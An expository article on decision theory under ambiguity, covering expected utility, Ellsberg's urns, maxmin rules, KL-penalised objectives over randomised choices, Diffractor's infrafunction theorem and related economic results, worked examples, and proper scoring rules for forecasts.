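# KL penalties, worst-case objectives and randomised choice under ambiguity

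## Risk, ambiguity and probability mixtures

Decision theory studies how to choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The decision-maker assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Under this rule, there is never a need to choose between two options by tossing a coin, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two options' expected utilities, which cannot exceed the larger.

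Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers also use rules that score a randomised choice as a whole and can rank it above choosing any single option for certain. The best known of these rules takes expected utility and subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed pattern of choice, with the departure measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Someone who follows this rule acts as if they were maximising expected utility against an imagined opponent who can pick the worst utility function within stated limits. Whether this gives anyone a reason to randomise is partly a question about ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which the decision-maker does not assign a single probability.

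### Expected utility

Write u(x) for the utility of outcome x and p(x) for its probability. The expected utility of a lottery is then

Σ p(x) u(x),

with the sum running over all outcomes. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put it on a formal footing in 1944. The feature that sets it apart, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain, is the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers lottery P to lottery Q. Now let a coin decide: on tails she gets a third lottery R whatever she does, and on heads she gets P or Q, as she chooses beforehand. Her choice makes a difference only on heads, so according to the axiom she should still choose P.

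The coin produces what decision theorists call a probability mixture. If heads has probability α, the mixture of P and R is αP + (1 − α)R, a single lottery that gives each outcome α times its probability under P plus (1 − α) times its probability under R. The mixture's expected utility is the average of the expected utilities of P and R with the same weights, so an equal mixture of a lottery worth 0.8 and a lottery worth 0.2 is worth 0.5.

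The theory so far takes probabilities as given, as they are for dice and roulette wheels. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended it to events whose probabilities are not given, such as horse races and the weather. He showed that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had a utility function and a single definite probability for each event.

### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use "risk" to mean unknown outcomes with known probabilities, and "ambiguity" to mean not knowing what weight to give to alternative probability models. Writers often credit the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, hence the label "Knightian uncertainty", although Knight thought that people form a probability estimate even when they have no frequencies to go on. The example that gave ambiguity its present meaning comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity,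 and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

Urn I contains 100 red and black balls, but the bettor does not know how many are red; it could be any number from 0 to 100. Urn II contains exactly 50 red and 50 black. The bettor faces one pair of bets at a time: either red against black from the same urn, or Urn I against Urn II for the same colour. She picks one bet, draws a ball from that urn, and wins $100 if the colour matches and nothing if it does not. She never has a free choice of both colour and urn. If she did, Ellsberg noted, she could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in Urn I, and this might change her choices. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for each colour they would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I.

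No single probability fits those choices. If u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0, either bet on Urn II has an expected utility of 0.5. A bettor who prefers to bet on red from Urn II rather than Urn I must therefore think the probability of red from Urn I is below 0.5. If she also prefers Urn II when betting on black, she must think the probability of black from Urn I is below 0.5, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Risk aversion cannot explain her choices, because all four bets have the same two prizes and the argument relies only on her preferring $100 to nothing.

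Ellsberg found that a good number of thoughtful people wanted to keep their choices even after being shown that these conflicted with Savage's axioms. Savage was among them when Ellsberg last asked him. Later experiments, which Machina and Siniscalchi survey, find the same general tendency among students, business owners, trade union leaders and actuaries. They also find that the effect shrinks considerably, but does not vanish, when subjects price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. It can reverse when the chance of winning is small. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer an unknown chance to a known chance of 10%, since the unknown one might be much better. Yoram Halevy found that subjects who treat a two-stage lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery it reduces to are typically indifferent to ambiguity, so some of the aversion may come from trouble with compound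 lotteries.

The best-known formal account is maxmin expected utility, due to Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. A person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set C of them in play, and judges each bet by the distribution in C that is worst for it. Let an act f be anything that fixes an outcome f(s) for each possible state of the world s. Its value is

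V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

Suppose the bettor thinks Urn I could contain any number of red balls from 40 to 60. The worst case is 40 red balls for the bet on red and 60 for the bet on black, so each bet is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a bet on Urn II. The contradiction disappears because the two bets have different worst cases. If C contains a single distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution, both bets on Urn I are worth 0.

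Maxmin keeps a weaker form of independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler require that mixing two acts with a third preserve their ranking if the third act is constant, meaning that it has the same outcome in every state, but not otherwise. Maxmin is also more pessimistic than the rule Ellsberg had in mind. He thought people facing ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without expecting the worst.

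### Distributions over options as points of a triangle

In the urn bets, chance comes from the draw. A decision-maker can also introduce chance by letting a random device pick the option. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. A distribution μ over these options gives them probabilities μ(A), μ(B) and μ(C), which add up to 1.

Every such distribution is a point in a triangle, called a simplex. The three corners are the pure choices, which give one option probability 1. The side from A to B contains the distributions that never select C, and the centre gives each option probability 1/3. If the triangle is equilateral with height 1, μ(A) is the distance from the point to the side opposite corner A, and likewise for the other two corners. The 50:50 mixture of two distributions is the midpoint of the line between their points. With four options the simplex is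 a tetrahedron, and with more options it has more dimensions.

An objective over distributions is a rule F that gives each point of the triangle a number to be maximised. It helps to think of F as the height of a surface above the triangle. What matters most about the surface is how its height at a midpoint compares with the average height at the two ends, μ and μ′:

- F is linear if F(½μ + ½μ′) = ½F(μ) + ½F(μ′) for every pair;
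- F is concave if the left side is always at least as large as the right;
- F is strictly concave if the left side is larger whenever μ and μ′ differ.

For an objective without jumps, whatever holds at 50:50 holds at every other proportion as well.

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. In the example, where A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, a mixture μ has expected utility 2μ(A) + μ(B), so a 50:50 mixture of A and C scores 1, the same as choosing B for certain. Because of this linearity, a mixture can be optimal under expected utility only if every option in it is optimal on its own, which is the first proposition in Diffractor's LessWrong post *infrafunctions and robust optimization*. In the example, the only optimal choice is therefore A with certainty.

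Under a concave objective, a mixture never scores below the weighted average of its parts, and it may score above all of them. For example, if the objective is the smaller of μ(A) and μ(B), choosing A or B with certainty scores 0, while an even mixture scores ½. This objective is concave but not strictly concave, because it is linear wherever μ(A) is the smaller number. Linear objectives also count as concave, so concavity alone does not guarantee that randomising helps. Strict concavity does not guarantee this either. It ensures that there is at most one best distribution, but that distribution may still be a pure choice if the objective rises steeply enough towards it.

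### KL divergence and the reference distribution

To penalise a distribution for straying, one needs a point to stray from. This is the reference distribution ν. In the running example ν gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and so sits at the centre of the triangle. The KL divergence of μ from ν is

KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/ν(x)),

with natural logarithms, and with a term counting as zero where μ(x) = 0. Hansen and Sargent arrive at the same quantity by another route, as one member of a family. Let n(x) be the ratio μ(x)/ν(x), pick a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, and average φ(n(x)) under ν. The choice φ(n) = n log n gives the KL divergence, and other choices of φ give other measures of discrepancy.

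Here is one case by hand. Let μ give A, B and C the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The ratios to ν are 3/2, 1 and 1/2, so

KL(μ‖ν) = ½ log(3/2) + ⅓ log 1 + ⅙ log(1/2) ≈ 0.203 + 0 − 0.116 = 0.087.

Individual terms can be negative, as the last one is, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when μ = ν. A pure choice of option x has a divergence of log(1/ν(x)), which is log 3 ≈ 1.099 for each corner here and would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 for an option with probability 0.01 under ν. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The even mixture of A and B has a divergence of 0.405 from ν, but the divergence of ν from that mixture is infinite because C has positive probability under ν and zero probability under the mixture.

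The penalised objective is expected utility minus (1/β) KL(μ‖ν), so a small β means a strong penalty. The table gives the value of this objective for β = 1.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | KL from ν | Penalised objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.099 | 0.901 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.099 | −0.099 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.099 | −1.099 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 1.095 |
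| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1.333 | 0.087 | 1.246 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The even mixture of A and B scores 1.095, well above the 0.401 average of the scores for A and B. This gap is due to strict concavity, which comes entirely from the penalty. The pure choice of A has the highest expected utility in the table but scores lower than three of the mixtures. With β = 10, the penalty on A falls to 0.11, and A scores higher than every other row.

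What ν represents depends on the use. It may record a habit, such as the share of days on which a commuter has taken the train, the bus or the car. It may be a default policy, such as what the staff of an office do unless somebody decides otherwise. It may also describe human behaviour when the decision-maker is a machine. Diffractor, for example, wants, among other things, a way to interpolate between an agent that picks the best result and an agent that imitates what a human would do. Commenters on the post disagreed about what such a ν should contain. One had in mind the things people do in a certain context through a certain interface, and granted that in practice only a trained approximation would be available. Another wanted ν to cover far more behaviour, arguing that a distribution of approved behaviour alone would leave the agent able to do too little, and doubted that anyone could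 know the imitated agent to be safe without first running it many times. What ν contains matters because the KL penalty rules out an option with ν(x) = 0 at any penalty strength, whereas a high enough utility can outweigh the penalty on an option with a small positive ν(x).

### Two things that may be ambiguous

Ellsberg's bettor knows what the prizes are worth to her but not the probabilities of the events. Machina and Siniscalchi mention an experiment by Kfir Eliaz and Pietro Ortoleva in which the probability of winning was fixed but the size of the prize was ambiguous, and subjects tended to avoid that ambiguity too. Those subjects presumably still knew how much they would value each sum. The problem is harder when the utility function itself is uncertain. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are then only estimates of what A, B and C are worth, and the estimate for A may be badly wrong.

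A worst case can range over a set of probability distributions or, as in Diffractor's post, over a set of utility functions. The KL formula is used in both settings, but differently. When the probabilities of events are ambiguous, it compares two distributions over events and penalises the adversary for moving away from a baseline model; economists call the resulting rule multiplier preferences. When the utility function is ambiguous, it compares μ with ν, two distributions over options, and penalises the decision-maker. This penalty has the same effect on her choice as an adversary who changes the utilities.

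## Concave objectives as worst cases over sets of utility functions

### Which distributions can be optimal

The expected utility of a distribution μ over options is μ(u) = Σ μ(x)u(x). It is linear in μ, because multiplying αμ(x) + (1 − α)μ′(x) by u(x) and summing over the options gives αμ(u) + (1 − α)μ′(u).

By Proposition 1 of Diffractor's post, the distributions that maximise expected utility are exactly the mixtures of optimal options. Suppose a distribution μ gives positive probability to option y, and option x has a higher utility. Moving the probability of y to x raises expected utility by μ(y)(u(x) − u(y)), so μ was not optimal. Conversely, a distribution that selects only options with the highest utility is optimal, because no average can exceed that utility. The post proves this for any bounded utility function on a compact metric space, which allows infinitely many options, such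 as all the numbers from 0 to 1. An optimal option need not exist in that case. For example, if u(x) = x for every number below 1 and u(1) = 0, there is always a better option, so no option or distribution is optimal. Diffractor takes the proposition to mean that an agent with a utility function will want to remove any randomness that sometimes selects a worse option, but the argument requires the objective to be linear.

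To see what a curved objective does, let A, B and C again have utilities 2, 1 and 0, with a reference distribution of 1/3 each. A penalty simpler than KL divergence is k times the sum of the squared differences between μ(x) and 1/3. Subtracting it from expected utility gives a strictly concave objective. At an optimum inside the triangle, shifting a little probability from one option to another has no first-order effect on the score, so u(x) − 2k(μ(x) − 1/3) must be the same number for all three options. That number is 1, the average of the three utilities, and hence

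μ(x) = 1/3 + (u(x) − 1)/(2k).

For k = 3, the optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which is a point inside the triangle, and its score is 1.167. For k = 1, the formula would make the probability of C negative, so the optimum is on the side of the triangle, at 3/4, 1/4 and 0. When k is 1/2 or less, the optimum gives A a probability of 1.

Adding the squared term instead of subtracting it makes the objective convex. The score of a mixture is then at most the weighted average of the scores at the corners, so some corner scores at least as high as the mixture. With k = 3, the corners A, B and C score 4, 3 and 2, and the centre scores 1.

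A strictly concave objective violates the independence axiom. In the earlier example where the penalty is subtracted, with k = 3, A for certain scores 0 and B for certain scores −1, so A ranks above B. If either choice is replaced with A when a fair coin lands tails, independence requires the ranking to stay the same. But A mixed with A is still A, which scores 0, whereas B mixed with A is the even mixture of the two, which scores 1, so the ranking reverses.

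This is a larger departure from expected utility than the best-known one, the Allais paradox, in which people pay a premium for certainty. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, points out that many theories built to fit the paradox keep a weaker axiom called betweenness, under which someone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent to any mixture of them. He replaces it with an axiom he calls Mixing, which allows the mixture to be better than the two lotteries but not worse. Almost all of the twenty experiments in a review he cites contradict betweenness, and in about half of those, most of the violations fit Mixing. Economists call preferences that satisfy Mixing convex, because the lotteries at least as good as any given one form a convex set. The term is confusing here because a concave objective produces convex preferences.

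### A curve as the lower edge of a family of lines

With two options the whole construction fits on a graph. Let A and B have estimated utilities of 1 and 0, let the reference distribution be even, and use the squared penalty with k = 1. If p is the probability of A, the penalty comes to 2(p − ½)² and the objective is

F(p) = p − 2(p − ½)².

Its graph rises from −0.5 at B to a peak of 0.625 at p = 3/4, then falls to 0.5 at A.

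A utility function V on the same two options gives a straight line, pV(A) + (1 − p)V(B). The line has height V(B) at the left end of the graph and V(A) at the right end. Conversely, any straight line across the graph is the expected utility of some utility function, whose two values can be read off at the ends. The line that touches the arch at p = t belongs to the function

V(A) = ½ + 2(1 − t)², V(B) = 2t² − ½.

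Subtracting F(p) from this line leaves 2(p − t)², so the tangent lies above the arch everywhere except at t, where the two meet. The table shows the heights of five tangents.

| Tangent at t | p = 0, or V(B) | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 3/4 | p = 1, or V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 1.625 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
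| 3/4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Lowest of the five | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The bottom row equals F at all five values of p. Between those values, the minimum of the five lines exceeds F by at most 1/32, and including the tangent at every t removes this gap. Maximising F is therefore the same as maximising expected utility against an adversary who sees p and then picks the worst utility function from the family.

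The tangent at t = 1/2 is the original estimate, with A worth 1 and B worth 0. To cut A to 0.625, the adversary has to raise B to 0.625, and to cut A to 0.5, he has to raise B to 1.5. He cannot lower both. The penalty is zero at the even distribution, so F equals the estimated expected utility there, and every line in the family lies on or above F. The adversary can therefore never push the expected utility of the reference distribution below its estimate. The same holds for any penalty that is zero at the reference distribution and never negative elsewhere.

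### The Fundamental Theorem of Infrafunctions

Diffractor's post generalises the picture. Call the set of utility functions open to the adversary the robust set, S. Given an objective F, collect every continuous function whose expected utility is never below F:

S = {V : μ(V) ≥ F(μ) for every distribution μ}.

Given a set S, recover an objective by taking the worst case,

F(μ) = inf over V in S of μ(V),

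where the infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound, a number that the values may approach without reaching. If the options form a compact metric space, then according to the post's Fundamental Theorem of Infrafunctions these two operations undo each other. They match each concave, upper-semicontinuous objective with one closed, convex, upper-complete set of continuous functions, and each such set with one objective. Diffractor calls either member of the pair an infrafunction. The set must also have at least one member, which the post leaves unstated, since the infimum over an empty set would be +∞.

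A worst case over linear functions is always concave. Against the mixture ½μ + ½μ′, the adversary must choose a single V, whose value is the average of μ(V) and μ′(V). Since μ(V) is at least the worst case for μ, and μ′(V) is at least the worst case for μ′, the worst case for the mixture is at least the average of the two separate worst cases.

Upper-semicontinuity means that the objective cannot drop suddenly at a limit. If a sequence of distributions approaches μ, then F(μ) is at least as large as any value that their scores approach. For example, an objective on two options that scores 0 for every genuine mixture and −1 for each pure choice is concave but not upper-semicontinuous. Any line that is at or above 0 between the ends is also at or above 0 at the ends, so the worst case over lines is 0 there instead of −1. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*,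 show that with finitely many options a finite-valued concave objective cannot jump upwards at a limit either, so upper-semicontinuity amounts to ordinary continuity. The post's theorem also allows a value of −∞, which the KL-penalised objective takes wherever μ uses an option that ν never selects, and the adversary can lower the utility of such an option without limit.

The three conditions on the set have a different purpose. They add functions that never change the worst case, so that two different sets cannot produce the same objective. A closed set contains the limits of its own sequences, and including a limit does not alter an infimum. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, and the average is never worse for μ than both of them. In an upper-complete set, raising the utility of some options in a member V gives another member, and an adversary never prefers the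 raised version. The post's robust set is therefore the largest set that yields the objective. In the example above it contains the tangents and every function above one of them, which amounts to all pairs with V(A) ≥ ½, V(B) ≥ −½ and

√(V(A) − ½) + √(V(B) + ½) ≥ √2.

### Proof for finitely many options

If F is a concave, upper-semicontinuous objective that takes only finite values, the worst case over the set S formed from F is never below F, by the definition of S. It remains to show that the worst case is never above F.

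With two options, F is a concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1. At any point strictly inside the interval, the curve has a supporting line, which touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. (If the curve has a corner at that point, it has more than one supporting line there.) The heights of the line at the two ends of the interval define a utility function. That function belongs to S, and its expected utility equals F at the point of contact, so the worst case there also equals F.

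The ends need more care because the curve may become infinitely steep there. Take the supporting line at a point t near 1, and let s be its slope. Its height at the right end is F(t) + s(1 − t). By concavity, s is at most the slope of the chord from any fixed point q < t to t. The chord's slope stays bounded as t approaches 1, so s(1 − t) has an upper bound that tends to zero. The heights therefore approach F(1), and they never fall below it. Hence the infimum at the end is F(1), whether or not any single line reaches it. With three options, the curve becomes a surface above the triangle and the lines become planes, each with its three corner heights as utilities. The argument for the ends then applies along a segment from the centre to the boundary point, and the same reasoning works with more options.

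Now let S be a set that meets the three conditions, and form F from it. Every member of S lies on or above F. Suppose some function W outside S does too. Because S is closed and convex, a separating hyperplane gives weights m(x), not all zero, for which Σ m(x)W(x) is strictly below the infimum of Σ m(x)V(x) over V in S. No weight can be negative, because S is upper-complete, so V(x) could be raised without limit while V stayed in S, driving the sum to −∞. Dividing the weights by their total gives a distribution μ with μ(W) below F(μ), which contradicts the assumption that W lies on or above F. For infinitely many options, the post uses the same two steps, with the Hahn–Banach theorem supplying the hyperplanes in spaces of functions.

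### Infimum or minimum

The half-circle F(p) = √(p(1 − p)) shows why the theorem needs an infimum rather than a minimum. A line lies on or above it if V(A) and V(B) are positive and their product is at least ¼. Choosing B for certain scores 0. The adversary can push V(B) down to 0.01 by setting V(A) to 25, or to 0.001 by setting V(A) to 250, but cannot make it 0. The KL penalty with a reference distribution that covers every option is also infinitely steep at the edges, so a worst utility function exists for mixtures of all the options but not for a pure choice.

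Corrao and colleagues prove in their note that an objective is an infimum of expected utilities if and only if it is concave and upper-semicontinuous, which matches one half of the post's theorem. They also show that the infimum is a minimum if and only if the objective has a supporting plane at every distribution, including those at edges and corners. This holds if the objective is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed number. In *A nonsmooth approach to nonexpected utility theory under risk*, Chatterjee and Krishna (2011) showed that a concave, Lipschitz objective over monetary lotteries is the minimum of a bounded family of expected utilities.

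Diffractor's post calls a function in the robust set minimal if no other member lies on or below it, and conjectures that an objective is continuous exactly when its minimal functions form a set with compact closure. With finitely many options, compact closure means that the minimal functions are bounded. The half-circle is a counterexample because it is continuous and concave, but its minimal functions are the pairs with V(A)V(B) = ¼, in which either value can be arbitrarily large. Bounded steepness, as in Chatterjee and Krishna's result, looks like the right condition to replace continuity.

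### The saddle point

In the arch example, the optimal mixture has p = 3/4, and the worst utility function against it makes A and B each worth 0.625. That function is flat. This is no accident of the example. Let m be the highest score that F reaches, and let μ* be a distribution that reaches it. The constant function that gives every option utility m has expected utility m under every distribution, which is never below F, so it belongs to the post's robust set. At μ* its expected utility equals F(μ*), so no other member of the set is worse for μ*. And since every distribution has expected utility m under it, none does better than μ*. The decision-maker cannot gain by changing the distribution, and the adversary cannot gain by changing the utility function. Such a pair is a saddle point, and it makes the order of the moves irrelevant:

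max over μ of inf over V of μ(V) = min over V of max over μ of μ(V) = m.

The equation can be used to check a claimed optimum. To confirm that 0.625 is the best guarantee available in the example, it is enough to verify that the flat function at 0.625 belongs to the robust set, because no mixture gets more than 0.625 under that function.

But the flat function does not explain why p should be 3/4. A person who knew only that A and B were each worth 0.625 could choose either one, or randomise with any probabilities. Under this function, choosing A for certain does as well as the optimal mixture. The mixture does better only under other functions in the set, such as the one that values A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. The worst function must be flat whenever the optimal mixture gives every option positive probability. By Proposition 1, the mixture is optimal for the worst function, so every option must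 be optimal for it too, and all options must have the same value.

If some option has probability zero at the optimum, the worst function can give a little more information. In the triangle example with k = 1, the optimal distribution was 3/4, 1/4 and 0, with a score of 1.458. One worst function gives A and B a utility of 1.458 and C a utility of 0.958. From this function one can infer that C should get zero probability, but not how to divide the probability between A and B. The constant function is also a worst case here, and it does not exclude C.

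Both players need a convex set to choose from. Suppose the adversary has only two functions, one that values A at 1 and B at 0 and another that values them at 0 and 1. An even mixture guarantees the decision-maker ½. If the adversary had to move first, she would see which option was worth 1 and take it. If he can also pick the average of the two functions, which values both options at ½, he can hold her to ½ even when he moves first. On the decision-maker's side, Cerreia-Vioglio proves a similar exchange of maximum and infimum for a person choosing from a convex menu of lotteries. The menu is convex if she can randomise over it freely. If she can't randomise in the arch example, the best she can guarantee is 0.5, by choosing A, although an adversary who moved first still couldn't hold her below 0.625.

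### Maxmin under risk

Economists had the central idea more than twenty years before the post. They approached it from the other end, by starting with a person's ranking of lotteries and looking for axioms under which some formula reproduces it. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, considered a continuous, convex ranking and gave conditions for it to have the form

V(p) = min over u in U of the expected utility of p under u,

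where p is now a lottery over outcomes and U is a set of utility functions. His decision-maker has only an unclear idea of what the outcomes are worth, forms many expected-utility evaluations, and acts on the lowest. This is the counterpart of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, with utilities in place of probabilities as the uncertain part.

Suppose there are three prizes, b, x and y, and two utility functions. Both value b at 1. One values x at 0.6 and y at 0, and the other does the reverse. If each option is valued at the lower of its two expected utilities, x and y are each worth 0 for certain, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.3. Cerreia-Vioglio uses a case like this to explain that a pessimist might like the coin toss because she already expects any definite choice to be wrong, so tossing makes her no worse off and gives her a chance of getting the right prize.

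Besides convexity, Maccheroni assumes that some outcome is at least as good as every lottery, and that the independence axiom holds for mixtures with this best outcome. In the example, replacing x or the coin toss with b half the time gives values of 0.5 and 0.65 respectively, which keeps their order because both utility functions give b the same utility. Mixing with the best outcome preserves the order for any set whose functions all give that outcome the same utility, and Cerreia-Vioglio's restatement of the model normalises the functions in this way. The functions in Diffractor's sets do not all give b the same utility, because an upper-complete set must contain functions that raise it.

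The assumption of a best outcome also limits what randomising can achieve. In Maccheroni's theory, a person who could choose any lottery would take the best outcome, b, and she randomises only when b is not on her menu. The squared penalty and the KL penalty do not fit his axioms in general, because under either penalty a mixture can beat every pure choice even when all distributions are available.

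Corrao and colleagues show that the minimum in Maccheroni's theorem should be an infimum. A half-circle alone would not refute the theorem, because it does not satisfy independence with respect to a best outcome. Their counterexample satisfies this condition. It has a best outcome with value 0 and two other outcomes with probabilities p and q. A circle, of radius 0.2 for example, touches the axis q = 0 at (0.2, 0) and the axis p = 0 at (0, 0.2). Every lottery on the far arc between these two points has value −1, and along each straight line from the best outcome, value is proportional to distance. The resulting surface is concave and continuous, but at (0.2, 0) it is infinitely steep: raising q from 0 to 0.002 raises the value from −1 to about −0.87. No plane can touch the surface there and stay above it, so no worst utility function exists for that lottery. Corrao and colleagues trace the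 mistake to an application of the Hahn–Banach theorem to functions with infinite values. The correction is minor, since the representation still holds with an infimum, and the post's theorem avoids the problem because its proof uses an infimum throughout.

### Rankings without a concave scale

Different numerical objectives can produce the same ranking, so an economist who observes only choices cannot tell them apart. In the arch example, e raised to the power F(p) ranks all mixtures just as F does, but its graph curves upwards near p = 0. It is therefore not the lower edge of any family of lines, and the post's theorem does not apply to it, although it does apply to F.

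Cerreia-Vioglio's theorem avoids the difficulty. For a finite set of outcomes, he assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, that it satisfies a mild form of continuity, and that it satisfies Mixing. These axioms hold if and only if the ranking has the form

inf over v of U(expected utility of p under v, v),

where v runs over all utility functions that give one chosen outcome a value of 1, and the function U is increasing in its first argument. The utility functions no longer enter on equal terms. U translates their expected utilities into a common unit and can also make some of them irrelevant, by assigning them a value of infinity so that they are never the worst. Maccheroni's model is the special case in which U leaves expected utility unchanged for the functions in his set and is infinite for all others.

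This is more general than the post's theorem and doesn't require a best outcome or a concave objective. However, the adversary minimises distorted expected utilities, which are harder to interpret as an option's true worth. Cerreia-Vioglio suggests that the uncertainty may concern the value of outcomes, future tastes or the degree of risk aversion. One of his examples is an environmental policy whose physical results have clear probabilities but unclear economic value.

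### Cautious expected utility

For lotteries over money, certainty equivalents give different utility functions a natural common unit. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) describes a person with a set W of increasing utility functions over money who computes a lottery's certainty equivalent under each function and values the lottery at the lowest. If she thinks an even chance of $10,000 could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her, she will pay at most $3,500 for it.

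In a well-known experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, more than half of 95 subjects showed the Allais pattern. They preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options only divides the chances of winning in the first pair by four, so expected utility can't explain both choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues aim to explain this pattern, and they reproduce both choices with just two utility functions, v₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and v₂(x) = x^0.8.

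| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under v₁ | Certainty equivalent under v₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

Someone with v₁ alone would choose the $3,000 prize both times, and someone with v₂ alone would choose the $4,000 prize. The cautious person switches because v₁ gives the lower value for the 80% chance and v₂ gives the lower value for both of the smaller chances.

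The axiom behind the model is negative certainty independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, then mixing both with any third lottery, in the same proportions, must preserve that ranking. A preference for the sure amount may not hold after mixing, because mixing can take away the appeal of certainty. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money over less, this axiom is equivalent to the cautious formula. It implies Mixing, so the cautious person never objects to a coin toss between two lotteries that she finds equally good. It also implies that she is indifferent between a lottery and any mixture of it with its certainty equivalent.

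The cautious model and the post treat sure outcomes very differently. In the cautious model, $3,000 for certain is worth $3,000 whatever the utility function, so caution never lowers the value of a sure outcome. In the post's arch example, the value of A for certain falls from an estimated 1 to a worst case of 0.5, and avoiding this loss is the reason to randomise. The cautious formula also need not be concave. With the single utility function √x, a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing has a certainty equivalent of $25, less than the $50 average of $0 and $100. The formula is therefore not an infrafunction as it stands, although it ranks options by ordinary expected utility in this case.

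The two theories also use different sets. Diffractor's is the largest that yields a given objective. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues rescale every function to run from 0 at the lowest prize to 1 at the highest, then show that there is a smallest set, which is unique once averages and limits of its functions are included. This set represents the person's firm judgements: she prefers one lottery to another under every mixture with a third lottery if and only if all functions in the set agree. One can also start from a person who makes only these unanimous comparisons and who takes a sure amount whenever she cannot compare it with a lottery. Her completed ranking is always the cautious one. A few observed prices are enough to start narrowing down the set, since they rule out any function that values a lottery below what she would accept for it. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio,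 Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) extends the idea to loss aversion and to the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for a thing one owns than one would pay to get it.

Certainty equivalents remove a difficulty that remains in both Maccheroni's formula and Diffractor's. Multiplying a utility function by 3 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but it can change which function gives the worst case. In the earlier example, one function values A at 1 and B at 0, the other values A at 0 and B at 1, and the best mixture gives each option a probability of 1/2. Multiplying the second function by 3 raises A's probability in the best mixture to 3/4. A worst case over expected utilities is therefore meaningful only if the functions share a unit, as they do when each is a possible error in one measured quantity. When they represent the tastes of different possible selves, somebody has to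 choose the unit, and money can serve as one only for options that have a price.

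## Scoring rules for forecasts and their concave entropies

A concave curve also appears as the lower edge of a family of lines in the theory of forecasting, where each line belongs to a forecast instead of a utility function. A scoring rule sets how much a forecaster is paid or charged, based on the probabilities she states and the event that then occurs. The computer scientist John McCarthy published a paper on such rules in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that he had imagined paying a weatherman for advice, and that the first problem was to find payments that would lead the weatherman to report his actual probabilities.

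Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p, and states q. The rule charges her S(rain, q) if it rains and S(dry, q) if it does not, so her expected loss is

S(p, q) = p S(rain, q) + (1 − p) S(dry, q).

The rule is proper if, for every p, stating q = p minimises this loss. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher loss. A rule that gives the same loss whatever she states is proper, but gives her no reason to be honest. The definition assumes that she cares only about her expected score, an assumption Border makes explicit in *Convexity and incentive design*.

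Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it does not. The derivative of her expected loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at the minimum, q = p. The Brier rule, which dates from 1950, adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where the event that occurred counts as 1 and the other as 0. The loss is then 2(1 − q)² if it rains and 2q² if it does not. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)², which is also lowest at q = p.

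Many reasonable-looking rules are improper. Suppose the loss is 1 − q if it rains and q if it does not. The expected loss is linear in q, so a forecaster who thinks rain more likely than not minimises it by stating 1. The table compares the three rules for a forecaster whose true belief is 0.7.

| Stated probability of rain | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
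| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
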